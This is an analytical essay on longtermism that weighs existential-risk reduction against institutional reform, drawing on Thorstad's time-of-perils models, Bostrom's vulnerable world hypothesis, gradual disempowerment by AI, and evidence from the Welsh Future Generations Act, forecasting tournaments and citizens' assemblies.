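Reducing this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20 per cent risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of getting a future worth five centuries, a gain of half a century's value (0.5v). Halving a 2 per cent risk adds one point to the chance of a future worth 50 centuries, which is also 0.5v. Removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century.

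Earlier, a $1 billion programme that cut existential risk by one in a million looked 50,000 times as good as a very good health charity, because we assumed the future would hold 10^16 lives. If the risk instead stays at 20 per cent per century and each century holds 10^10 lives, the expected number of future lives is only 5 × 10^10, and the programme saves 50,000 of them in expectation. The charity would save 200,000 with the same money.

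Thorstad tries several ways of making the value of reducing risk large again. If each century is better than the last, so that value grows with the square of time, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the present century. If value grows with the cube of time, as in Tarsney's spacefaring case, the same cut is worth about 60 times as much as the present century. But if the risk were only 0.2 per cent, cutting it by a tenth would be worth about 50,000 times the present century in the first case and 75 million times in the second. So the more dangerous someone thinks the world is, the less they should expect to gain by making this century safer.

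Lasting reductions in risk also help less than one might expect. An institution that removed all risk for three centuries and then collapsed would add three centuries' worth of value. Cutting a 20 per cent risk to 10 per cent for ever would raise the value of the future from 4v to 9v. The gains are large only when the risk is already low. Cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent for ever would add 500v.

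The *Longtermist institutional reform report* from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, makes the same point with yearly figures. If the chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has less than a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, because 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.368. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, humanity would need a yearly risk about 1,400 times lower.

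### A short time of perils

The payoff can be very large if the danger is temporary. Thorstad models a time of perils in which humanity faces a high risk, r, for N centuries and a much lower risk, s, in every century after that. Reaching safety is then worth V = v(1 − s)/s, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1)V

The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the perilous centuries, which is never more than fv. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of being safe. If r is 20 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth has the following value, in multiples of the present century's value:

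| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

For two centuries of peril and a later risk of 0.1 per cent, a draft of the paper gives 160 in its text, but its formula gives 16. If the later risk were one in ten million per century, humanity would last about a billion years on average. With two centuries of peril, the cut would then be worth 160,000 times the value of the present century.

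So the period of peril must be short, and the risk afterwards must be very low. Someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life ahead if they survive, should take great care. If they faced the same chance every day for a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might as well enjoy the time left.

People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies, and later technologies will probably be more powerful still. Ord suggests that risk could still fall sharply because humanity may grow wiser, acquiring collective virtues such as unity and patience. Thorstad doubts that these could do enough. Unity would make preventing a global catastrophe at most 20 times as important to a country with 5 per cent of the world's people, because even if it cared only about its own citizens, it would already count a twentieth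 of the benefit. As for patience, some countries have appointed commissioners for future generations, but Thorstad expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

The argument about unity concerns how much more governments would want to reduce risk, which may be a poor guide to how far the risk would fall. If an arms race exists only because two countries fear each other, uniting them would end it, but the risks from pandemics, accidents and future inventions would remain.

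Settling space would not end the perils soon either. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at one in six, but the risk from natural causes such as asteroids at only one in ten thousand. An AI or a pathogen that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars too. Settlements light-years apart might have years to prepare for a disaster that began elsewhere, but building them would take millennia.

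### Why a modest chance of safety may be enough

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a Forum post replying to Thorstad, objects that nobody should be certain the risk will stay constant. Its example is the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which used an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. If we give equal weight to 0.1 and 0.01 per cent, the chance of surviving 10,000 years rises roughly 4,000-fold, to about 18 per cent. Nearly all of that chance comes from the lower rate.

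The post puts the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk stays at 20 per cent a century for ever, and a 10 per cent chance that it falls to one in ten million a century after this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, is then worth about 0.02 × 0.1 × 10^7 = 20,000 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk were certain to stay at 20 per cent. When a reader asked why the probability should be 5 per cent and not 0.5 or 50, the author admitted it was a subjective judgement. But even at 0.5 per cent, the cut would be worth 1,000 centuries.

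This is a strong reply to the claim that high risk makes prevention unimportant. Anyone who rejects it must either think lasting safety is almost impossible or share Tarsney's unease about letting unlikely but enormous payoffs decide what we do, though 5 per cent is not a tiny probability. But the reply does not favour survival over better institutions, because a longer future also makes every lasting improvement more valuable. If the risk does stay at 20 per cent, a reform that made every future century 1 per cent better would be worth only 0.04v. Constant high risk therefore weakens the case for both kinds of longtermist work and strengthens the case for charities that help people now.

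The same post distinguishes dangers that build up over time from dangers humanity meets once. Each year with nuclear weapons adds to the chance of nuclear war, while the danger from creating superintelligence may end once we get through it. Even then, something would have to deal with the other dangers. Ord puts existential risk this century at one in six overall and one in ten from AI. On those estimates, if the AI danger passed completely and nothing else changed, a risk of about 7 per cent a century would remain, and the future would be worth about 12 centuries.

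### Must lasting safety come from institutions?

Ord calls a state in which existential risk is low and stays low "existential security". There is a simple argument that only institutions can provide it. Most measures against present dangers stop working over time, as treaties lapse, stockpiles go out of date and safety teams lose their funding. New dangers will also appear that nobody can identify yet. Keeping risk low for thousands of years therefore requires something that outlives its founders, notices each new danger and acts on it. Founders Pledge divides that job into foreseeing, understanding, preventing, preparing for, responding to and recovering from catastrophes. It points out that a world that could not recover from disasters would have to be extremely good at preventing them.

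If this is right, institutional reform could do more to reduce existential risk than work on today's threats. Suppose the risk this century is 20 per cent and the combined risk in all later centuries is 80 per cent. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a hundredth, to 19.8 per cent, raises that chance by 0.04 percentage points, while cutting the later risk by a hundredth, to 79.2 per cent, raises it by 0.64 points, 16 times as much.

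Reducing present dangers could easily be more valuable instead. If the risk is one in six this century and one in six for the whole of later history, the two cuts are equally valuable, and this century's risk is surely easier to influence. Later generations may also reduce the risk without our help, perhaps so far that our institutions could lower it little further. A catastrophe this century would destroy any new institutions, and reform may be too difficult in the first place.

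A deeper problem is that the effects of institutions also fade. Anyone who dismisses a disarmament treaty because it will lapse within decades needs a reason to expect a parliamentary committee for future generations to last longer. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine that institutions founded today, or their descendants, will still be fighting existential risk in millions of years.

Institutions may not need long-lasting effects to help keep risk low. Suppose the period of high risk lasts two centuries, with a 20 per cent risk of existential catastrophe in each. The chance of getting through both is then 64 per cent. A measure that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, and then lapses raises that chance to 65.6 per cent. An institution whose effect halves every hundred years, so that it cuts the risk by a tenth this century and a twentieth in the next, raises it to 66.4 per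 cent. The institution's gain is about one and a half times as large, even though the same rate of fading made reform look nearly worthless when its only aim was to improve the distant future.

Something else would then have to end the perils, and many people expect advanced AI to do it. In the comments on Riley Harris's *Summary* (2023) of Thorstad's paper, a Forum user called Larks complained that AGI is the main reason people believe in a time of perils, yet Thorstad sets it aside in a footnote. Another reader, Jeremy Gillen, thought AGI with the right goals should permanently reduce other existential risks. A third, titotal, defended leaving such a large topic out of one paper and called it wishful thinking to expect AI to lower every risk almost to zero.

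Wei Dai, also in those comments, gave a reason to expect very low risk even without a perfectly benevolent AI. Once a civilisation has invented nearly everything it can, no new technology will surprise it, and it can build defences against every threat it knows. Risk would stay high only if some threat had no defence, or if the defence cost so much that nobody would pay for it. He put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20 per cent.

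Even if AI makes humanity safe, institutions may be part of the reason. A single AI system that could suppress every existential risk on Earth would do the work of a world government, and people would need to decide who instructs it and how to correct its mistakes. Alignment research could make such a system possible, but it wouldn't settle those questions. Still, the prospect of such a system weakens the claim that we must first build human institutions able to last for millennia. They may only need to get us through one very dangerous period.

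### How weak institutions let catastrophes happen

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly white balls, or beneficial technologies. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People in this condition also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

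| Weakness | Bostrom's imagined example | What could prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|
| A few people can cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
| Powerful states gain by attacking first | One surprise attack can destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons | An authority that can restrain states |
| Many people each do a little harm | Global warming is several times worse than in reality | An authority that can make every state regulate |
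| Nobody sees the danger | A physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter | More study beforehand; coordination alone would not help |

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also sets the threshold for devastation well below existential catastrophe, at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. So his argument is more direct evidence that weak institutions threaten civilisation than that they threaten its whole future.

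Races are dangerous because they can make a terrible gamble look sensible. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not, but Bostrom asks what the leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have done if they had found a 1 per cent chance of ending all life and needed ten more years to settle the question. Suppose they thought that waiting gave Germany a 20 per cent chance of getting the bomb first, and that this outcome would be a tenth as bad as the end of life on Earth. The expected loss from waiting would be 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the loss from ending all life, compared with 1 per cent for going ahead. They would then run the test, although both countries would be safer if each could verify that the other was waiting.

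Governments also underpay for safety when most of the benefit goes to foreigners. If a country has 5 per cent of the world's population, a $10 billion measure that brings $100 billion of benefits worldwide is worth only $5 billion to it. This cannot explain every failure, because the package that Shulman and Thornley proposed would be worth its cost for Americans alone. A US government that declines to fund it is neglecting its own citizens. Founders Pledge suggests reasons for such neglect, including short election cycles and officials who lack the relevant knowledge.

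War between great powers could be a risk factor, something that makes other existential risks worse even if it would not itself be an existential catastrophe. Governments at war might build biological weapons, deploy AI systems before testing them properly and abandon agreements that limit both. Suppose existential risk this century is 15 per cent if the great powers stay at peace and 25 per cent if they fight, and that the chance of war is 20 per cent. The total risk is then 17 per cent. Diplomacy that halved the chance of war would reduce it to 16 per cent, as much as eliminating a separate threat of about one percentage point. The ten-point effect of war is the most doubtful of these figures, because great powers have never fought each other with today's technology.

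The Cold War gives some evidence about whether governments can solve such problems once they see them. Bostrom notes that both sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. The same history also gives some reason for hope, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and treaties have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. Scholars disagree about how much of this was luck.

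### Losing control without a revolt

Institutions might also stop serving people even if every AI system does what its owner wants. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures treat people fairly well partly because they need human work. Voting and consumer choice give people some direct control, but employers also need workers with money and skills, governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers who will obey. If AI can do all these jobs better, that protection disappears.

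In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI replaces most workers, people lose their main source of income, and businesses have less reason to supply what those people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to an oil-funded government, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. An AI police force could also stop protests before they grew, and it would not refuse orders out of sympathy, as human officers might.

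Competition makes the process hard to stop. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One keeps people in charge of important decisions and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other hands those decisions to AI and grows by 5 per cent. After 50 years, the first country's economy is 38 per cent as large as the second's. Its leaders may give up this policy long before then, even if most citizens in both countries would prefer to keep control.

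One institution also can't easily make up for the failure of another. If AI takes people's jobs, the state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. But people would then rely on the state for their living when it no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people retain, limiting what AI may decide or own, taxing its profits, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the problem. They also expect limits on AI to help only temporarily, because countries and companies would have strong reasons to evade them.

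In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks such accounts leave out resistance. They include plenty of feedback that speeds the process up and none that slows it down, so the society they describe slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In the past, people have organised against technologies they feared and changed how societies used them. Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of very powerful AI to cause social upheaval, which could redirect or reverse its development.

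That is a good reason to doubt any prediction of a smooth decline, but it is weaker reassurance about how things will end. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they worry that companies and governments would use their growing power to defeat the attempt. Jedlička himself expects serious conflict, which could be dangerous in itself. Opposition is most likely to work while governments still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so the timing of any reform matters a great deal.

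Institutional reform has a role in preventing gradual disempowerment that alignment research can't fill, because the problem remains even when each AI system faithfully follows its instructions. But not every version would be an existential catastrophe. People might keep comfortable incomes and lose only their share of influence. Kulveit and colleagues would still regard that as an enormous loss of potential, but someone who thinks AI successors could create a good future may disagree.

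### Who should decide which risks to take?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise how a small community has defined and studied existential risk, and call its dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach". In the 2024 version, they argue that this approach defines existential risk as the loss of enormous future value, based on utilitarian, longtermist and transhumanist assumptions that most people do not share. (Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond present human limits.) They call this undemocratic in a field that claims to speak for humanity, especially since its views suit the interests of elites who are adding to the risk.

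They also point to where the money comes from. By December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy, started by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had given over $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million to work on potential risks from AI. A few people's judgements have therefore had a large effect on which dangers get attention, though this doesn't show that the research is wrong.

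Democratic control has practical advantages too. The people who profit from a dangerous technology usually bear only a small part of the risk, while voters as a group bear much more. Public scrutiny can also restrain extreme measures that experts might justify by appealing to trillions of future lives. The main drawback is that voters may care little about the distant future, as Thorstad suspects. However, Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more on prevention does not depend on voters caring about it.

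### When better institutions increase the danger

An institution can become more competent without acquiring better aims. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. The Manhattan Project was a remarkable feat of organisation. Many of its scientists justified their work by the danger of a German bomb, yet they kept working after Germany's defeat. A forecasting team that identifies the most dangerous pathogens could help a health ministry choose vaccines or an army choose weapons. So a reform that makes one government more capable may increase the danger if that government is in a race with another.

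Strong global institutions could stop races, but they raise the problem from the earlier example, in which a world government prevented extinction but made the future worse. Bostrom describes the surveillance that might be necessary if anyone could cause mass destruction. Everybody would wear a device with cameras and microphones, AI would check the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers would investigate. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The same system could help a despot crush every rebellion. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to show that another system worked better, and advanced AI could make capture easier.

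Waiting until the danger is obvious is risky because international agreements can take decades, while someone could publish instructions for a new weapon in minutes. Bostrom considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but accepts that its existence would make oppression more likely. He reaches no overall verdict on whether the protection is worth that danger. Narrower rules avoid much of this dilemma. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. That would guard against some engineered pandemics without monitoring the whole population, but it would do nothing about threats that need no special equipment.

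It is also hard to know whether institutions that speed up economic growth make humanity safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that growth might raise existential risk at first and lower it later, because richer people gain less from extra consumption and are more willing to pay for safety. In his model, risk rises with the output of consumer goods and falls with the output of safety measures. Thorstad replies that AI and engineered pathogens are dangerous because of advances in technology, not because people consume more. He adds that the optimistic result assumes societies spend the right amount on safety, an assumption that people worried about existential risk generally reject.

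Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, add that faster progress reduces the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. They conclude that faster progress typically increases total risk only if policy fails badly enough or the speed itself adds enough danger. In the 2025 version, they find that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high.

Suppose humanity must pass through five levels of technology before it is safe, with a 0.1 per cent risk in each year and a 1 per cent risk from the experiments needed to reach each new level. If each level takes 50 years, the chance of getting through all five is 74 per cent. If each takes 25 years, it is 84 per cent. But if moving faster raises the risk from each set of experiments to 4 per cent, the chance falls to 72 per cent, lower than at the slower pace. The two paces are equally safe if moving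 faster raises that risk to about 3.4 per cent.

Hurrying may be especially dangerous with AI. In a Forum discussion of the growth model in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader raised Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that adding people and computing power speeds up work on unsafe AGI more easily than work on safe AGI. Greater wealth may also fail to make countries more cautious if they fear one another. A government willing to give up some consumption for safety may still spend its extra income on a dangerous technology because it expects a rival to do the same.

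## Can anyone deliberately improve how societies are governed?

The Effective Institutions Project, a working group that looks for ways to improve decisions at powerful organisations, distinguishes two ways to improve an institution: bringing its aims closer to the interests of everyone it affects, and making it better at achieving aims that are already good. A government that spends its new wealth on racing a rival may already be very competent, and making it more competent might only make the race more dangerous.

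In a simple model, an institution's effect on the world is its aims multiplied by its competence, where aims run from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal) and competence from 0 to 1. With aims of 0.2 and competence of 0.5, the effect is 0.1. Adding 0.1 to competence raises the effect to 0.12, while adding 0.1 to aims raises it to 0.15. If aims were −0.2, more competence would make the world worse. Commissioners for future generations mainly try to change a government's aims, while forecasting teams try to raise its competence.

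### The Welsh law

In 2015 Wales passed the Well-being of Future Generations Act, the first law of its kind. It requires councils, health boards and other public bodies to set objectives that serve seven national goals, and to meet present needs without compromising those of future generations. An independent commissioner advises these bodies and reviews their work but can't overrule them.

The best-known decision that the law seems to have changed came in 2019, when the Welsh government dropped a plan to spend £1.4 billion on 22.5 kilometres of motorway around Newport. The commissioner had argued that the road was incompatible with the Act and that public transport would do more for the quarter of Welsh families without a car. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues note in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* that the first minister at the time publicly confirmed that the Act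 had been instrumental. Wales's transport plan has since stopped treating new roads as the default.

Even in this case, it is hard to say how much the commissioner achieved. The office costs about £1.6 million a year, or £16 million over a decade. Suppose cancelling the road left Wales £140 million better off. The office would then have covered a decade of its costs through this decision alone if it raised the chance of cancellation by about 11 percentage points. But the road was expensive and environmentally damaging, so ministers might have cancelled it anyway.

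Evidence about the rest of the public sector is less encouraging. Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025), which covers how public bodies applied the Act between 2020 and 2025, concludes that the Act is "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Most bodies had built their long-term objectives into their main strategy, but some had given the Act little or no explicit thought. Two of four new regional committees missed the legal deadline for publishing any objectives. The number of homeless people living in temporary housing roughly tripled between August 2020 and January 2025, from 3,577 to 11,203. The Act was meant to encourage prevention and did not prevent this rise, but that doesn't prove it failed, since the pandemic and inflation hit Wales in the same years.

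The Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, reviewed the law's first ten years in *Fit for the Future?* (2026) and found mixed progress. Several witnesses, including a former commissioner, told the committee it was hard to show that the Act had caused any particular decision. Campaigners pointed out that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. The commissioner's budget is about 5p for every £1,000 the Welsh public sector spends. The committee wants the next government to consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges, though some public bodies fear that stricter enforcement would replace cooperation with box-ticking. The government has planned its own evaluation but has not yet carried it out.

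### Strong powers and short lives

Israel gave its commissioner more power. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created the post in 2001, and Shlomo Shoham held it from 2002 to 2006. According to *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), a profile by FDSD, a charity that studies democracy and sustainable development, he could examine any bill that might harm future generations and attach an opinion to it. He could also demand information and delay legislation while he prepared his opinion. Critics complained about the cost and interference in other committees' work, and the Knesset abolished the post after one parliamentary term. Hungary created a commissioner with comparable powers in 2007, but four years later it reduced the post to a deputy under its general human-rights commissioner.

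Finland's Committee for the Future, which has lasted since 1993, has a much more limited role. Once each parliamentary term, it responds to a government report on long-term issues such as growth and population change. It takes no part in routine legislation. Averchenkova and colleagues credit it with getting parliament to discuss the long-run effects of current policy, which is a weaker achievement than changing a decision and much harder to measure.

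They count 19 parliamentary bodies of this sort worldwide, of which 15 were still active in 2026. Most of the bodies are young, so this survival rate is less impressive than it sounds. Of the three that began before 2011, only Finland's has kept its original form. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill conclude from the examples of Israel and Hungary that bodies with vetoes or similar powers are currently too partisan to survive an election, and that reformers should begin with something more modest.

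But giving up power to last longer isn't always worth it. A commissioner who changes ten decisions a year for five years changes as many as a committee that changes one a year for 50 years. Having little power doesn't guarantee survival either. The US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 that couldn't block anything, and closed it in 1995 after it had produced about 750 studies. In a 1990 survey, 91 per cent of congressional staff had rated its reports useful or very useful, and one analysis found that its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion.

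### Better forecasts

Forecasting has much better evidence behind it, at least as a technique. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which teams estimated the probabilities of world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, won. According to 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions*, the team found that the best forecasters combined many kinds of information instead of relying on a few studies or one trend, and that a combination of their forecasts tended to be more accurate than even the best individual's.

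It may seem odd that an average can beat everyone who contributes to it. Forecasting tournaments commonly use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Suppose event A happens and event B does not:

| | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 50% | (0.01 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.13 |
| Ben | 50% | 10% | (0.25 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.13 |
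| Their average | 70% | 30% | (0.09 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.09 |

Ann knew something about A and Ben knew something about B. The average uses what both knew, and squaring penalises large errors more than small ones.

These successes mostly concern well-defined questions about the next year or so. 80,000 Hours considers it unproven that anyone can reliably do much better than chance on vaguer questions or on events more than a few years away. Existential risk is especially hard to forecast because forecasters get almost no feedback. If one forecaster puts the risk at 0.1 per cent a year and another at 1 per cent, the chance of 20 years without a catastrophe is 98 per cent on the first estimate and 82 per cent on the second. That outcome is only 1.2 times as likely on the lower estimate, so it would do little to show which forecaster was right.

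A better forecast also has to change what somebody does. Suppose a health ministry will stockpile vaccines only if it thinks the chance of a pandemic in the next five years is above 10 per cent. Raising its estimate from 3 to 6 per cent makes no difference, but raising it from 8 to 12 per cent could save many lives, provided the minister reads the forecast and believes it. American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market for about a decade, and British officials opened a forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar in 2020. These projects show that governments have some interest in forecasting, but not that they act on the results, and little is known about how much decisions in large organisations improve when forecasts get better.

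### Voting rules and citizens' assemblies

Some of the clearest evidence that voting rules affect policy comes from Brazil, which introduced electronic voting machines in stages during the 1990s. Many less educated voters had been filling in paper ballots wrongly, so officials threw their votes out. The economist Thomas Fujiwara found that the machines greatly increased the number of valid votes. State governments then moved spending towards health care, and less educated mothers had more prenatal visits and fewer underweight babies.

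Reformers who want politicians to think further ahead often suggest longer terms of office. Argentina twice used lotteries to decide how long some legislators would serve, and the economists Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi found that those with longer terms worked harder, by measures such as attendance and bills introduced. But a hard-working legislator may still care only about the next few years. Averchenkova and colleagues know of no evidence that longer terms would automatically lead legislators to consider the future more when making laws, and warn that voters would have to wait longer to remove bad representatives.

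Multiparty democracies that govern by coalition seem to adopt less short-sighted policies than two-party systems. However, countries didn't adopt their electoral systems at random, so a more cooperative political culture could explain both the system and the policies. Other ideas, such as giving parents extra votes for their children or giving young people's votes more weight, face strong objections that they undermine political equality.

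Citizens' assemblies are made up of ordinary people, chosen at random instead of elected, who study an issue and make recommendations. Ireland set up a 100-member assembly in 2016. John and MacAskill report that its deliberations led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion, and that they substantially shaped the country's climate plan. But Irish politicians had argued about abortion for decades and had themselves put the question to the assembly. The assembly may have given them political cover for a vote they would eventually have held.

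Neither of those subjects tests whether an assembly would protect people in the distant future. Experiments by Keishiro Hara and colleagues come closer to testing this. Participants were more likely to support long-term policies when asked to deliberate as if they belonged to a future generation, but they didn't have to pay for those policies or win an election afterwards.

### Designs for longer-sighted government

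John and MacAskill trace political short-termism to three kinds of cause. Politicians lack information about the future, they care more about the present, and their institutions reward quick results even when they are well informed and well motivated. Since no single reform would fix all three, they propose four:

| Proposal | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Research institutes inside government | Independent experts choose their own topics and publish reports on long-term trends and policies, which the legislature might have to answer |
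| Futures assembly | Between 50 and 250 randomly chosen citizens serve for about two years on a high salary and advise on behalf of future generations |
| Posterity impact statements | Anyone proposing a law with long-term effects must publish them and plan to reduce the harms, and might have to pay an insurance premium against the damage |
| Upper house for future generations | Randomly chosen citizens, some of them experts, can propose or block laws |

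They think governments could adopt the first three now, but call the upper house speculative. Its members' pensions would depend on how well things had gone some decades later, according to agreed measures or a later house's judgement. Each house would then have a reason to please its successors, who would have to please theirs.

Those pensions would be a poor way to reward the most important work. Suppose the house cuts the annual chance of an existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, which lowers the chance over 30 years from about 3 to 1.5 per cent. Even without the house's work, there would be about a 97 per cent chance of no catastrophe, so those setting the pensions could hardly tell whether the work had helped. Members who wanted a good pension would do better to pursue goals that officials can easily measure, such as lower public debt.

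Founders Pledge works backwards from the future it wants, a world with lasting protection from existential risk and suffering, and with continuing progress for all conscious creatures. That world would require institutions that can foresee and withstand catastrophes and that serve everyone. In the next few years, reformers would therefore study these problems, persuade officials to use the results, and give politicians reasons to consider future people, perhaps through formal representatives for those people.

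Such a plan can fail at any step. Suppose researchers must find a good reform, officials must adopt it, it must change policy, the change must last, and the long-run effect must be good. If each step has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the plan has about a 3 per cent chance of working. It could still be worth a lot of money if the benefit were large enough, but nobody has measured any of these probabilities for a reform aimed at the distant future.

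The plan could also do harm. Founders Pledge worries that publicity about catastrophic risks could give dangerous people ideas, that concern for future generations could become the cause of one political party, and that weak projects could draw money away from better ones. It therefore favours research and building credibility first, along with work in small, well-run countries, where reformers may gain influence more easily and be less likely to cause a disaster. Other countries might then copy what works. Wales is a fair test of this idea. Its law has attracted attention around the world, but it hasn't been properly evaluated, so other countries can't yet know whether it is worth copying.

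*Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) makes a more general case for "institutional longtermism", the view that we should often give significant weight to expected long-term effects when we judge institutions. Institutions control enormous resources, affect how a society handles almost every problem, and shape the institutions that come after them. Future technology may also make their effects larger and longer-lasting. But Schmidt and Barrett explicitly don't conclude that an individual longtermist should work on institutions instead of something else. One person may have almost no chance of improving even an enormously important institution.

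They are also more confident about the next few thousand years than about the next few million. The case for improving institutions for people in that nearer period needs fewer controversial assumptions, partly because it doesn't depend on existential risk falling to almost nothing. They suggest making present institutions "better at getting better", for example by encouraging experiments and learning from the results, because we can't foresee which institutions our descendants will need.

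Suppose one reform makes a society 10 per cent better at once, while another raises its yearly rate of improvement from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent. After a century, the second reform has also made the society about 10 per cent better than it would have been, and the advantage keeps growing. But if every society eventually reaches the same limit, the second reform only helps the society reach it sooner, which in Ord's terms is closer to an advancement than to a lasting enhancement.

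### Does history favour broad reform?

Supporters of broad work often point to history. Campaigns to abolish slavery, win votes for women and establish constitutional government improved life for many generations. It is hard to name anyone before the twentieth century who helped the distant future by preventing a specific global catastrophe they had foreseen. If earlier reformers did the most good by improving society in general, perhaps we should do the same.

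Economists have measured the benefits of some of these reforms. American states gave women the vote at different times, which allowed Grant Miller to compare them. He found that after women gained the vote, politicians quickly raised spending on public health and child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent.

The comparison with targeted work is unfair, however, because until 1945 people knew of hardly any threats to humanity's survival that they could target. Suppose reformers launched 1,000 broad campaigns and 20 succeeded, while other people made ten targeted efforts and two succeeded. A history of great successes would include ten times as many broad campaigns as targeted ones, even though each targeted effort was ten times as likely to succeed. More recent targeted work against global dangers has had some clear successes. Health workers eradicated smallpox by 1980, and governments agreed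 in 1987 to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

A history of great successes also leaves out the reforms that failed. The League of Nations didn't prevent a second world war. Germany's 1919 constitution gave all adults the vote and guaranteed many rights, but its emergency powers helped Hitler destroy it. Communist revolutionaries promised to end exploitation and built governments that killed millions of people. Many of these reformers were as confident as the abolitionists, so reformers' confidence is a poor guide to which reforms will work.

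Hindsight makes successful reforms look easier to predict than they were. We also judge them by values that the winners helped to pass on. If defenders of slavery had won permanently, they might have taught later generations to regard abolition as a dangerous mistake. Slavery would still have been wrong, but this possibility makes our approval of past reforms weak evidence that reformers can tell in advance what will be good.

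We also don't know what would have happened without these campaigns. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and nearly every country has since followed, which suggests that another country would soon have gone first. Abolition may have depended more on the campaigners, since slavery had existed in many societies for thousands of years, and MacAskill has argued that its end was not inevitable. But abolition is an awkward example of broad work, because abolitionists attacked one specific wrong, mostly for the sake of people already suffering from it. Their success better supports fighting a clear injustice than designing institutions to handle unforeseen problems in the distant future.

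### Can anyone predict even the direction?

David Manheim, a researcher and experienced forecaster, raised a deeper objection during the Forum's 2025 debate week. He argued that we know the most plausible sources of existential risk and at least some ways to reduce them, if only by not creating the dangers ourselves. But societies, in his view, are so complex that most attempts to improve the far future could help in some plausible futures and do harm in others. Since we don't know how likely those futures are, we can't tell whether a reform's long-run effect will be good or bad.

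Suppose a reform will permanently make the future either 1 per cent better or 1 per cent worse. If it has a 60 per cent chance of helping, the expected gain is 0.2 per cent of the future's value, which would be enormous. At 51 per cent, the expected gain is 0.02 per cent, and at 49 per cent there is an equal expected loss. If Manheim is right, nobody can tell whether the chance is 51 or 49 per cent.

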